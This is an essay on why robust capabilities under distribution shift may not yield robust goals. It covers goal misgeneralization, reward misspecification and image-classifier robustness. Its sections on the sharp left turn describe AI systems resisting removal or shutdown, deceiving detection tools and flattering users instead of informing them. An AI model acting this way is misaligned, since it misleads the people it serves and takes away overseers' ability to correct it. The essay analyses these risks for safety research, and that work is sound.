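# Why robust capabilities under distribution shift may not imply robust goals

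## What is the difference between a robust capability and a robust goal?

Machine-learning models are often used in situations that differ from their training. Researchers call this difference a distribution shift, describe the unfamiliar inputs as out-of-distribution, and call a model robust if it keeps working across the shift. For a model that only labels images, "working" means getting the label right. A system that acts can also fail by keeping all its skill but using it for something nobody intended. AI safety researchers don't yet know whether progress against one kind of failure brings progress against the other.

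Suppose a company trains an assistant on bookkeeping questions, and accountants rate its answers. They check every figure, and an answer pleases them exactly when it is right, so throughout training, pleasing the user and helping the user are the same thing. After the company releases the assistant, a man uploads a business plan that counts some of its revenue twice. He has already quit his job for the plan and hopes to hear that it is ready.

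A capability is what a system can do or predict, whatever it is trying to achieve. Spotting the double-counted revenue and guessing what the man hopes to hear are both capabilities. The intended goal is the outcome the developers wanted the system to pursue, which here is helping the user. The learned goal is the outcome the system's behaviour steers toward, and an observer can identify it only in situations where the possible goals would lead to different behaviour. Pleasing the user is a proxy, an outcome that coincides with the intended goal in training but can diverge from it afterwards. The accountants' ratings fit both goals equally well, so an observer can't tell from them which one the assistant has learned.

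Developers build such assistants in stages. In pretraining, the first and largest stage, a model learns to predict broad data such as internet text or captioned images. Post-training then shapes how the model behaves, using examples or rewards. Since people cannot rate millions of answers, developers often train a reward model to predict how people would rate an output, and use its scores instead. We can divide any of these networks into a representation (the internal features that encode the input) and a readout (the part that turns those features into a score, a choice or a preference). A network might have quite reliable features for both "this figure appears twice" and "this user is hopeful", and the readout determines how much each counts.

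### Two axes

Vladimir Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed two axes for robustness, one for capabilities and one for alignment, the match between what a system pursues and what its developers or users intend. Engineers usually measure robustness as a single number, the drop in score between familiar and unfamiliar data. The idea of two axes came out of his work with Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues on *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), which describes an agent that earns reward for reaching doors in mazes where every door is red. In those mazes, "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects that are not doors, the agent may navigate as well as before but go to the red objects.

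Capability and goal can each hold up or fail, which gives four possible outcomes for the man with the business plan. If both hold up, the assistant finds the double-counted revenue and tells him. If only the goal holds up, the assistant tries to check the plan but makes a mistake, perhaps because the layout is unlike anything in its training, and gives him an honest wrong answer. If neither holds up, he gets muddled figures and encouragement that doesn't quite fit his plan. If only the capability holds up, the assistant understands both the plan and the man, and writes three persuasive pages that avoid the revenue line and argue that the plan is ready.

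That last outcome is goal misgeneralization: a system stays competent in a new situation but pursues something other than the intended goal, although the training reward was correct. On the usual single number it looks just like the honest botch, since both count as a bad answer. (The two outcomes without capability are hard to tell apart in any case. A system that fails at everything gives little evidence about what it was steering toward.)

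Mikulik thought the competent failure was generally the more dangerous one, and suggested that we might prefer some systems to be totally confused in a new situation. A capable enough agent could, for example, hinder attempts to shut it down. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives a small example with measured rewards. A game agent had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert bot. When the researchers flipped its view upside down, it got stuck, which did little harm because doing nothing or moving at random usually earns a reward of 0 or 1. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully around every obstacle and accumulated negative reward, doing much worse than an agent moving at random.

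Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022) explain in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* how greater capability can make an agent's behavior worse. They consider an agent that plans with two learned parts. A transition model, $p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})$, predicts the next state from the last state and an action. A scorer, $p(r_t \mid s_t)$, predicts the reward in each state, and the agent uses it to evaluate plans. Improving the transition model normally reduces failures in new situations, but if the scorer has a systematic bias, the agent also gets better at planning toward the wrong outcomes. An assistant that gets better at predicting the man's reactions can use that skill to break the news gently or to flatter him more effectively.

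An incompetent system can still do serious harm. If it controls a ventilator, for example, it can kill a patient. But a capable system with a wrong goal can do worse, because it can steer into states that an accident would be unlikely to produce. Its failures also take longer to detect, since people notice muddled figures sooner than they notice a problem with a well-written endorsement.

### Wrong goal or wrong reward

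The persuasive endorsement could instead have arisen because the accountants were tired and rated agreeable answers above correct ones. The training signal would then have rewarded something other than what the company intended, which is called reward misspecification, and the assistant would have learned exactly what was rewarded.

To the man, a misspecified reward and a misgeneralized goal look identical. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes them by scoring the unwanted behaviour with the training reward. A high score means the reward was misspecified, and a low score, like the sphere agent's, means the goal misgeneralized. For the assistant, this would mean asking the original accountants to grade the endorsement.

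The two problems need different remedies. If the raters are tired, the ratings themselves have to improve, because having the same raters mark many more business plans would only teach more flattery. If the raters are careful, their marks are fine but the training set covers too few situations. It then helps to add hopeful founders with bad plans, so that the raters can mark cases where pleasing a founder doesn't help them. Shah and colleagues list this kind of diversity as one general remedy. Another is to keep several models that all fit the training data and let a human decide where they disagree. They also warn that training always holds many features of the world fixed, and nobody can list them all in advance. They give the example of a scheduling assistant that learned to book restaurants before the pandemic.

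Much of the literature uses "outer alignment problem" for a gap between what developers intend and what they reward, and "inner alignment problem" for a gap between what they reward and what the system ends up pursuing. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes that both can occur at once. Outsiders often cannot tell which they are looking at. InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store although its developers had tuned it to be harmless. Perhaps its training contained mostly innocuous questions, so that "be informative" fitted the ratings as well as the intended goal did. But the raters also had instructions to put helpfulness first, and might have preferred the shoplifting advice. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, and Shah and colleagues left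 the case open.

Reward models make it even harder to separate misgeneralization from reward misspecification. Suppose the accountants rated every answer correctly, but the reward model learned from those ratings to favour an agreeable tone. The reward model has misgeneralized from the ratings. The same flaw is a misspecified reward for the assistant, because the assistant trains on the reward model's scores.

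### When a network has a goal

One can reasonably doubt that a network has a goal at all. Hubinger and colleagues note that a bottle cap keeps water in the bottle without pursuing that goal itself, because the goal was its designer's. They reserve the word "optimizer" for a system that searches internally among possible outputs or plans for ones that score well on an objective represented inside it. Behaviour alone doesn't establish that a system works this way. They use a separate term, "behavioural objective", for whatever a system appears to be optimizing, judging by its behaviour.

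Shah and colleagues use a less demanding definition, which doesn't refer to inner desires. A system's behaviour is consistent with a goal in a given setting if it performs the corresponding task well there. The system is capable of a task if a little tuning, by a prompt or a small amount of extra training, would quickly get it to perform the task well. Goal misgeneralization then requires that the system could do the intended task in the new setting but doesn't, and that it does some other task well. We could test the assistant's capability by adding a line to the prompt that asks for every error in the plan. If it immediately points out the double-counted revenue, it was already capable of finding the error.

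This looser standard is enough for most questions about safety, because behaviour is what does the harm, but it risks letting in the bottle cap. One answer is to ascribe a goal only where the goal explains behaviour better than a mechanical rule would. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, borrow three examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A falling stone is easier to predict from Newton's laws than from a wish to reach the ground. A thermostat could go either way. The policy network of AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, is a huge list of weights under any mechanical description, while "it wants to win at Go" is short and predicts a lot. They turn this into a calculation. Let $\tau$ be the observed sequence of actions, $p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)$ its probability averaged over a set of candidate goals, and $p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$ its probability averaged over a set of simple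 input-output rules. With even prior odds, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid \tau) = \frac{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau)}{p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) + p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)}.$$

Langosco and colleagues tested the formula in a small grid world. It gave a probability of 0.9999 of being an agent to a policy that walked reliably to where its target used to be, and about 0.07 to one that had memorized a route and got lost when its starting point moved. So the method distinguishes a wrong goal from a lost skill, at least when the candidate goals are the squares of a small grid. They concede that it quickly becomes intractable in larger environments, and nobody has a list of a language assistant's candidate goals. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether behaviour can distinguish agents from non-agents even in principle.

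Deciding which goal a system has is even harder. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the same behaviour can be explained by different combinations of a goal and a way of pursuing it, and that preferring simple explanations does not settle which combination is right. The flattering assistant might have the goal of pleasing people and plan well, or have the goal of helping them and plan badly because it mistakes praise for help. A commenter on Mikulik's note gave what seems the right practical reply, that the theorem covers observation without further assumptions, while in practice people can prompt a system, retrain it a little and see what changes.

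Knowing an agent's goal may not be enough to predict what it will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives a thought experiment about a medical system that has learned the exact effect of two treatments and maximizes a known outcome. Patients then start taking a second drug that fixes their blood pressure. Two internal models of the disease match all the earlier data perfectly but differ on these new patients. Under one, the average outcome is 0.2 for the first treatment and 0.8 for the second. Under the other, it is 0.8 for the first and 0.4 for the second. The system could be using either model, so an observer who has only seen its past behaviour cannot predict which treatment it will choose.

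A system may also pursue the right goal half-heartedly. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, measured how much of its available skill a model applies to a task:

$$\mathrm{GD} = \frac{\text{actual score} - \text{score of random choice}}{\text{score its skills would allow} - \text{score of random choice}}.$$

They estimated the skills separately, on subtasks. Most of the eight models they tested, all from early 2025 or earlier, scored below 1. Many could estimate a block's height from noisy measurements when that was the whole task, but took too few measurements when they needed the heights to build a tower. This kind of shortfall is neither a missing capability nor a rival goal, though a hasty observer could mistake it for either.

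Looking inside a network helps somewhat in identifying its goal. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model, GPT-OSS-20B, walk through grids to a goal square, and trained probes (small classifiers that read a network's internal activity) to recover what it encoded. The probes found a rough map of the model's own position and the goal's, and the model's moves mostly agreed with that map. When the grid contained a useless key, the model still reached the goal in 98.9% of runs, but it picked up the key in 17% of them, and three quarters of its wasted moves went toward the key. The study tested one mid-sized model in a toy world. The prompt also told the model where to go, so finding the goal square in its activations doesn't show what a model would pursue when nobody has named the goal.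 For now, a learned goal is best treated as a tentative prediction about what a system will steer toward when different possible goals would lead it to act differently.

### From robust skills to robust goals

An optimistic inference from recent progress runs like this:

1. As models grew, their perception and prediction became more robust to distribution shift.
2. The same networks learn the goals.
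3. So learned goals will become more robust too.

If goals become more robust as capabilities do, an assistant that gets better every year at reading unfamiliar business plans should also get more reliable about telling a user that his revenue figures are wrong. One view is that capabilities generalize further than goals, so improvement in skills is poor evidence about goals. The opposing view is that goals built on robust pretrained representations are robust too.

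## What exactly became more robust as models grew?

The most careful measurements behind the first premise come from image classifiers. Much of this work uses ImageNet, a collection of photographs with 1,000 labels such as "drake" and "payphone". Researchers train a network on about 1.2 million of the photographs and measure its ordinary accuracy on others from the same collection. They then test it on images gathered in a different way, such as sketches of the same objects. A shift counts as natural if the images are unaltered, and as synthetic if someone has added noise or blur to existing ones.

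### Accuracy on the line

A network can score well on shifted images because it copes unusually well with the change, or simply because it is a better classifier everywhere. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, found a way to separate the two. They took 78 standard networks and plotted each one's accuracy on ImageNet's own test set against its accuracy on ImageNet-V2, a later set that three of the researchers had helped to build by repeating the original procedure. Every network did worse on the new set, although people do about equally well on both, and the points lay almost exactly on a line. The line gives the shifted accuracy to expect at any level of ordinary accuracy. Effective robustness is what a network achieves beyond that:

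$$\rho(f) = \mathrm{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\mathrm{acc}_1(f))$$

Here $\mathrm{acc}_1$ is the ordinary accuracy of network $f$, $\mathrm{acc}_2$ is its shifted accuracy, and $\beta$ is the fitted line.

To take an example with invented numbers, suppose the line is $\beta(x) = 1.1x - 20$, in percentage points. Network A scores 90% on ordinary images and 79% on shifted ones. The line also gives 79%, so A's effective robustness is zero. Network B scores 70% and 65%. The line gives 57%, so B's effective robustness is 8 points. Most users should still choose A, which gets more of the shifted images right. But B does better under shift than its ordinary accuracy would suggest, so a researcher would want to know how its developers trained it. (The real fits use a stretched scale on both axes, because accuracy can't exceed 100%.)

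The pattern is surprisingly general. For *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), Miller, Taori and colleagues trained and tested more than 3,000 models on several kinds of image. For ImageNet-V2 the line fitted with an $R^2$ of 0.996 (1 is a perfect fit). On smaller image sets, old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same line as modern networks. Changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more data of the same kind moved it along the line but not above it. Better models did become more robust in the sense that they made fewer mistakes on shifted images, but the improvement was only about what their ordinary accuracy would predict.

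Miller and colleagues offer a simple mathematical model of why a line appears. Two classes of input form round clouds in a space with $d$ dimensions. The shift multiplies the distance between the clouds by $\alpha$ and their spread by $\gamma$, and also pushes their centres in a random direction. For a linear classifier,

$$\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_2) \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{acc}_1),$$

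where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the stretched scale, and the error shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{d}$. In a space with many dimensions, a random push is nearly at right angles to whatever direction the classifier relies on, so it hardly affects the answers. The proof requires the push to be independent of the classifier. If an adversary who knows the classifiers chooses the direction, the line can disappear.

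The relation between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under shift also disappears on some real data. Miller and colleagues found that tumour-detection models with 95% ordinary accuracy scored anywhere from about 50% (chance) to 95% on tissue slides from a new hospital. Hospitals stain and photograph tissue differently, so some of the models may have come to depend on the staining. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) shows that the relation can even reverse when the training labels contain errors and the inputs contain many irrelevant features, so that models with higher ordinary accuracy do worse under shift.

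### CLIP and its training data

For years almost nothing lifted a network far above the line. Taori and colleagues tested 86 networks that used techniques meant to improve robustness, and most of the techniques gave no protection against natural shifts. More varied training data helped slightly on several of these shifts. Networks trained on a billion Instagram images, for example, gained about 1.5 points.

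OpenAI's CLIP gained far more. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million images from the web with their accompanying text. For each image, the network was trained to pick the matching text from 32,768 snippets. CLIP can classify an image by comparing it with descriptions such as "a photo of a dog" and "a photo of a cat" and choosing the better match, so it needs none of ImageNet's labelled examples.

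OpenAI's announcement, *CLIP*, compares the CLIP model with ResNet-101, a standard network. Both get 76.2% on ordinary ImageNet images. On ImageNet-V2, ResNet-101 falls to 64.3% and CLIP to 70.1%. On ImageNet-R, which consists of paintings and other renditions, ResNet-101 gets 37.7% and CLIP gets 88.9%. CLIP's score rises partly because ImageNet-R uses only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) later investigated the cause of these gains. The table gives CLIP's lead on five shifts, from Fang and colleagues' slides on the paper.

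| Test set | What it contains | CLIP's lead over ResNet-101, in points |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-V2 | New photographs, gathered by the original procedure | 6 |
| ImageNet-R | Art and other renditions | 51 |
| ObjectNet | Objects with random backgrounds, rotations and viewpoints | 40 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | Black-and-white sketches | 35 |
| ImageNet-A | Photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified | 74 |

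The last row exaggerates the difference. ResNet-50 is a smaller version of ResNet-101, so the set's makers had in effect picked images that were hard for ResNet-101. The CLIP model in the table also has a different architecture from ResNet-101, but CLIP's advantage remains when the architecture is the same. *Interpreting CLIP* (2023) compared networks with the same architecture on five natural shifts and found that, for each architecture, CLIP models with broad pretraining were the most robust. Networks trained on ImageNet's labels typically lost more than half of their ImageNet accuracy on the shifted images.

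CLIP differed from earlier classifiers in several ways at once, and Fang and colleagues tested the differences separately. They recovered the original Flickr titles, descriptions and tags for 463,622 ImageNet photographs, then trained one network on the photographs with this text and another on the same photographs with plain labels. Both fell close to the same line, well below OpenAI's CLIP, so learning from language did not by itself make a network more robust.

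They also ran the test in the other direction, with about 15 million varied Flickr images. One network learned its features from the images alone, then learned to classify from labels that the researchers found by searching the captions for class names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% under shift. A CLIP model that used all the captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two had about the same effective robustness. Neither the wording of the prompts nor CLIP's matching objective explained the gain, and Fang and colleagues relied on Radford and colleagues' earlier finding that architecture and model size didn't matter. That left the diversity of the training images as the explanation. Language helped indirectly, because nobody has to label images that already have captions.

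The phrase "as models grew" is therefore misleading about the cause. Training on more images is not enough either, since Taori and colleagues found that a network trained on 300 million images still lay slightly below the line. The variety of the images probably has to suit the shift. Miller and colleagues found that pretraining on ImageNet lifted models off the line for wildlife cameras but not for satellite photographs. They conjecture that ImageNet's many viewpoints help when a camera is in a new position but are of little use when every picture is taken from directly above.

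It is also unclear how much of this should be called robustness. CLIP was trained on images from the web, which include many sketches and paintings, so a sketch that is out-of-distribution for ResNet-101 may not be for CLIP. On handwritten digits, CLIP's accuracy was only 88%, against 99.75% for people, and OpenAI attributed this to poor generalization to images that its pretraining didn't cover. Fitting a new readout to ImageNet raised CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by almost ten points but didn't improve its average accuracy under shift. *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models* (2024) found that CLIP beat standard networks on seven natural shifts but not on ImageNet-C, a set of images with artificial damage such as noise and blur. It seems fairest to say that CLIP's training covered many more of the kinds of images used in the tests.

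### What still fails

CLIP's successors can discuss an image in conversation, but they still have odd weaknesses. *VLM-RobustBench* (March 2026) tested current vision-language models, which take in images and text together, on damaged images. The models often coped with severe noise and compression, but enlarging an image or distorting its shape slightly could lower their scores by up to 34 points. Model families failed in different ways, and more parameters did not reliably help. Models released since then may do better.

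Other weaknesses concern the content of the image. According to *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of the field, models that do well on everyday photographs may do much worse on medical images, charts and screenshots. It also describes tests in which swapping the colours of two objects or editing a number in a chart changes the correct answer, but the model often gives the same answer as before. *Beyond Standard Benchmarks* (2026) reports that targeted training can make such models more robust to natural variation, though it often makes them worse in other ways. *Are Reasoning Vision-Language Models Robust to Semantic Visual Distractions?* (2026) points out that most robustness tests degrade the image and so mainly test perception. Its own tests add meaningful distractors, which can cause reasoning errors even when the model perceives the image correctly.

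Language models can learn misleading associations between sentence structure and subject matter. If questions with a certain grammatical pattern are nearly always about geography in the training data, a model may associate the pattern with geography and do worse when that pattern appears in a question about something else. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that language models rely on such associations. Its results for GPT-4o and Llama-4 are more tentative because outsiders can't confirm that those models were trained on the data in question. The paper didn't test reasoning models.

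### A test with two targets

In nearly all of these tests, someone decides the correct answer in advance, and the score is the share of cases in which the model gives it. All other answers count as equally wrong, so two classifiers that label a photograph of a cow on a beach "seashore" get the same mark, even if one can't make out the cow and the other sees it clearly but has learned to name the background.

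A fixed-target test of this kind measures whether a model can still do one particular task after the shift. Finding out which goal a system has learned requires two candidate targets, the intended goal and a proxy. Let $g(x)$ be the response that the intended goal calls for in situation $x$, and $h(x)$ the response that the proxy calls for. The training set should contain only cases where $g(x) = h(x)$, and the test set only cases where $g(x) \neq h(x)$. The tester then counts how often the system follows $g$, how often $h$, and how often neither.

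*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes a setup like this for a text classifier. The intended task is to tell whether a restaurant review is positive. The training set keeps only positive reviews that mention the ambiance and negative reviews that don't, 4,038 in total. A model can classify all of them correctly either by judging the sentiment or by checking whether the review mentions the ambiance. The test set has 4,279 counter-examples, such as a review that calls the room lovely but the food bad, or one that praises the meal without mentioning the room.

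With only two labels, every answer on a counter-example matches exactly one of the two targets, sentiment or ambiance. A model that guesses at random gets the sentiment right about half the time, while a model that gets it right only 10% of the time is detecting ambiance with 90% accuracy. On a fixed-target test, 10% would just look like a worse failure than 50%.

For an agent, recall the mazes in which every door is red. The test mazes would each contain a blue door and a red object that isn't a door. Here are invented results for two agents in 100 such mazes:

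| | Reaches the blue door | Reaches the red object | Reaches neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 20 | 75 | 5 |
| Agent B | 20 | 5 | 75 |

A benchmark that counted only how often each agent reached the door would give both agents 20%. But A navigates well and mostly goes to red things, while B is mostly lost. A careful tester would place the door and the object equally far away on average, because otherwise an agent that goes to the nearest thing would seem to have a preference. The tester would also run both agents in unfamiliar mazes with red doors, to see whether B has trouble with new layouts in general or only when the red door is missing.

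The same design would work for the bookkeeping assistant. The tester gives it flawed business plans from founders who hope for praise, and counts how often it reports the flaw and how often it endorses the plan. As a control, the tester also asks it to list every error, which shows whether it can find the flaw at all.

Ordinary accuracy can't predict the outcome of such a test, because both targets score perfectly in training by construction. There is also little reason to expect accuracy on the line. In Miller and colleagues' mathematical model, the line appears because the shift is unrelated to the features a classifier relies on. A goal test deliberately changes the feature that some systems may rely on, which makes it closer to the adversarial case.

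### Spurious cues are proxies too

Image robustness has some bearing on goals. A spurious cue is a feature that accompanies the right label in the training data but may not elsewhere. In one standard example, a set of bird photographs, the type of bird correlates with the background. A classifier that has learned to recognize water instead of waterbirds has learned a proxy, much like an assistant that has learned to please users instead of helping them.

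Seen this way, some fixed-target benchmarks are goal tests on which nobody recorded the second target. A black-and-white sketch has no colour and usually little background, so a network that depends on those cues will fail on it. CLIP's 35-point lead on sketches is hard to explain unless it depends on them less than ResNet-101 does. OpenAI itself conjectured that standard models "cheat" on benchmarks, like a student who revises only from past exam papers. If that is right, diverse data did more than sharpen the networks' vision. It also made them more likely to learn the rule that people had in mind, and this is real evidence for the optimistic inference. (Varied training has helped with the goals of game agents as well.)

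How far the evidence reaches depends on why diverse training data made models more robust. A photograph of a cow on a beach, with a caption that mentions the cow, is a counterexample to the rule "name the background", and the caption supplies the correct answer. The web contains huge numbers of such examples, so nobody has to know in advance which cues a network might misuse. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of spurious cues for large vision-language models, notes that annotating such cues across web-scale training data would be impractical.

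The bookkeeping company has no such supply of ready-made counter-examples. Photographers caption pictures of cows on beaches without being asked, but someone has to collect flawed plans from hopeful founders. A million more questions from people who only want their figures checked would make the training set larger and more varied in subject, but pleasing and helping would still earn the same reward.

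## Why might goals generalize less well than capabilities?

The accountants' ratings contain a lot of information about arithmetic and almost none about whether the assistant should please people or help them. Several AI safety researchers, whose slogan is that capabilities generalize further than alignment, think this is typical and becomes more dangerous as systems become more capable.

People who say that goals generalize less well than capabilities mostly mean that ordinary training reliably produces general skill but not the intended goal, and that nobody discovers the wrong goal until conditions change. The claim is easily misread as saying that a system could acquire the intended goal and then lose it in unfamiliar conditions while keeping its skills. The flattering assistant, for example, never had the goal of helping and only appeared to have it while accountants were asking the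 questions.

Some of their arguments give a reason to expect a wrong goal, while others only remove a reason to expect the right one. In the second case, developers might still get the right goal in another way.

### Feedback from the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the best-known argument in MIRI's *AGI Ruin* (2022), a list of reasons why he expects advanced AI to kill everyone. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where he works.) In outline:

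1. A system with false beliefs makes predictions that fail, and training then corrects whatever produced them.
2. Questions about how the world works have roughly one set of right answers, so these corrections all push the same way.
3. Many different goals fit the training cases. If a system has one that differs from the intended goal only elsewhere, none of its predictions fail because of it.
4. So training improves beliefs and methods over a very wide range of situations, but improves goals only where somebody checks them.

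A bank statement can reveal the bookkeeping assistant's false belief that the double-counted revenue is real, because that belief will make its forecast of the founder's balance wrong. But no bank statement can show that the assistant is wrong to prefer pleasing founders to informing them, since that preference isn't a prediction about the balance.

One objection is that developers also train on human preferences. A badly rated answer raises the loss (the error score that training tries to lower), just as a failed prediction does. Companies work hard to collect examples of safe behaviour, and they can use AI to produce more. Feedback from human preferences might therefore be as powerful as feedback from failed predictions.

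This is right as a description of the training algorithm, since a network's weights change in the same way whatever the loss measures. But the company can check a forecast against the bank balance, whereas a rating depends on the judgment of an accountant who may be tired or deceived. To find and fix faults in its ratings, the company has to ask more people, who may make the same mistakes. It also isn't obvious what to ask them, because what people say they want often differs from what they choose, how satisfied they feel at the time, and what they think about it a year later.

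Human judgement may still be good enough to rule out the worst outcomes. People's preferences seem to be inconsistent mainly in borderline cases, and almost everyone will reliably say they don't want to be killed. But people need to understand what a plan would lead to before they can judge it. Researchers have proposed schemes to help with that, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other before a human judge. These schemes depend on deception generally being easier to expose than to commit, which is an open question.

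Another reply is that a system need not want its reward, because reward is a signal that changes the network. Suppose developers penalize a model when they catch it lying. The update weakens whatever computation produced the lie, and what replaces it could be honesty, a narrow rule such as "be honest where a person would lie", or something stranger. A flawed reward might therefore still produce a good goal, but a flawless reward might also produce a bad one, so this reply doesn't show that goals generalize as well as beliefs.

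Yudkowsky's argument applies to current models, because they already learn from both kinds of feedback. But it only removes a reason for optimism. It shows that nothing corrects a system's goal in situations that nobody checks, but not which goal the system will have in them.

### Competence with a free parameter

In *A Central AI Alignment Problem*, Nate Soares (2022) observes that very different kinds of training seem to produce the same general competence. Chess, chemistry and bookkeeping, for example, all teach a learner to plan ahead and check its assumptions. He compares good reasoning to an attractor, a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points, as rain from all over a valley ends up in one lake. This general competence works for almost any goal, and no comparable process draws the goal toward the one that developers intended. Soares concludes that competence does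 not determine the goal.

We can make this a little more exact. Suppose a system chooses the action

$$a^* = \arg\max_a \sum_s P(s \mid a)\,U(s),$$

where $P(s \mid a)$ is its estimate of how likely action $a$ is to lead to outcome $s$, and $U(s)$ is how much it values that outcome. Better estimates help with almost any $U$. Now take two value functions, $U_1$ and $U_2$, that agree on every outcome that comes up in training. A system with either one makes the same choices there and earns the same reward, however good its estimates become. Improving $P$ therefore gives no information about which of the two the system has.

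The argument so far only gives us no reason to expect the right goal. Soares goes further with a story about an imaginary company that uses games and simulations to train its systems to follow objectives written in English, to let certain characters remove them from a game, and to avoid strip-mining the landscape in Minecraft. Everything works, and the company concludes that alignment is easy. Then one system becomes far more capable. Its training not to dismiss bad news still works, because being competent includes facing bad news, but its training to accept removal breaks down, because almost any goal is easier to achieve for a system that is still running. Soares calls this moment the "sharp left turn".

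The part about shutdown does predict a particular kind of wrong behaviour, whatever the system's final goal is. Yudkowsky compares training against this behaviour to teaching a system that understands arithmetic that 222 + 222 = 555. The system might give that answer on the training problems, but the exception conflicts with everything else it knows. He also reports that MIRI tried and failed to find a coherent formula for an agent that would let people shut it down but not try to cause the shutdown. This seems a serious problem for a system that makes long-range plans, but it matters little for an assistant that answers one question about a spreadsheet and stops.

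Critics can question whether real systems divide into $P$ and $U$. Ideal planning takes far too much computation, so any workable system relies on shortcuts, and its skills and aims may be mixed together in them. People seem to care about many things at once, and few try to remake the world for just one of them. A program that designs chips could be very valuable without pursuing anything outside chip design. This is a fair objection to extrapolating from an idealized agent, but the game agent skilfully followed the wrong bot even though, as far as anyone knows, it had no neat division into $P$ and $U$ either.

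One can also accept that the goal is a free parameter and argue that it is easy to set. Training GPT-3, a language model from 2020, cost millions of dollars, while tuning it to write summaries cost thousands. It learned language from billions of words but needed only thousands of human judgements to become useful at a task. If a goal is mostly a pointer to something the system already represents, greater capability makes alignment easier. Beren Millidge has argued that alignment generalizes further than capabilities, the reverse of the slogan. But the pointer may still be to the wrong thing, because ratings like the accountants' are consistent with both helping people and pleasing them.

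The sharp left turn combines several predictions that could fail separately:

- Capabilities extend to many domains for which nobody trained the system.
- They do so in all these domains at about the same time.
- They do so suddenly.
- The methods that kept earlier systems aligned stop working during the change.
- People don't notice in time, or notice and can't find a remedy.

The danger doesn't require all of these. Capabilities could spread gradually, one domain at a time, and still lead to disaster if people failed to respond. The failure of a single method could also be enough, for example if a tool for detecting deception missed the deceptions of a more capable system. So evidence of smooth progress doesn't refute the worry, although it does bear on the last item. If each system is only slightly more capable than the one before, developers can test their methods on the weaker system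 before relying on them for the stronger one.

Soares's version is hard to test in advance. Language models answer moral questions as well as other questions, but he doesn't count this as evidence against his view. In the terms used here he is right, because knowing the approved answer is a capability. He does admit that most of the advance warning he expected has already arrived, so people who are sceptical now will probably stay sceptical until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, and that seeing AI pass certain capability thresholds without a left turn might too, but he can't specify the thresholds.

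### Description length

The description length of something is the length of the shortest program that specifies it. A common argument uses this idea to explain why training would find competence before it finds the right goal:

1. Training favours solutions with short descriptions.
2. The principles of good reasoning are short, because the same few work everywhere, and the laws governing the world are fairly simple too.
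3. What people value takes much longer to describe, and so does "do what the person in charge means".
4. So training will find general competence earlier than it finds the intended goal.

Yudkowsky holds a view of this kind. He thinks that general intelligence has a relatively simple core and that alignment has none.

The argument seems to compare the wrong things, however. A competent system already knows a lot about people, and the intended goal competes with proxies for a place in that system. It doesn't compete with intelligence. Let $K$ be everything the system already represents, and let $L(g \mid K)$ be the number of extra bits needed to pick out goal $g$ once $K$ is available. If every extra bit halves a goal's prior probability, then for an intended goal $g$ and a proxy $h$,

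$$\frac{P(g \mid K)}{P(h \mid K)} = 2^{\,L(h \mid K) - L(g \mid K)}.$$

Suppose that "help the user" takes 30 bits to specify beyond the laws of intelligence, and "please the user" takes 20. The proxy then starts out about a thousand times as probable. If the numbers were swapped, the intended goal would have that advantage instead. The length of the laws of intelligence doesn't affect the ratio, because it is the same for both goals. The advantage goes to whichever goal is simpler in terms of concepts the network already has, and there is no agreed way to measure that for a language model.

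Mistakes by raters can favour a goal of winning their approval over a goal of being correct. Yudkowsky points out that human raters make regular errors, which a short description can capture. Suppose that raters give 10,000 ratings and that 200 of these ratings wrongly favour an agreeable answer (the numbers are invented). A learner that assumes the ratings track correctness has to store those 200 as exceptions, and specifying which ones they are takes about 1,400 bits. But if the errors all occur late in the afternoon, the rule "after four o'clock, the agreeable answer wins" covers them in perhaps 50 bits. The shortest complete account of the ratings includes that rule. If the errors were random, no such rule would exist, and the learner would do best to treat them as noise.

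A learner that is better at finding patterns therefore models the accountants more accurately and what the company wanted less accurately. Unlike the comparison of lengths alone, this argument gives a reason to expect a particular wrong target, namely whatever the raters approve of, including their mistakes. It applies to current methods, most directly to reward models, whose only task is to predict ratings. An assistant trained on a reward model's scores will not necessarily come to want high ratings for their own sake. More accurate ratings would help either way, because the problem here is a misspecified reward.

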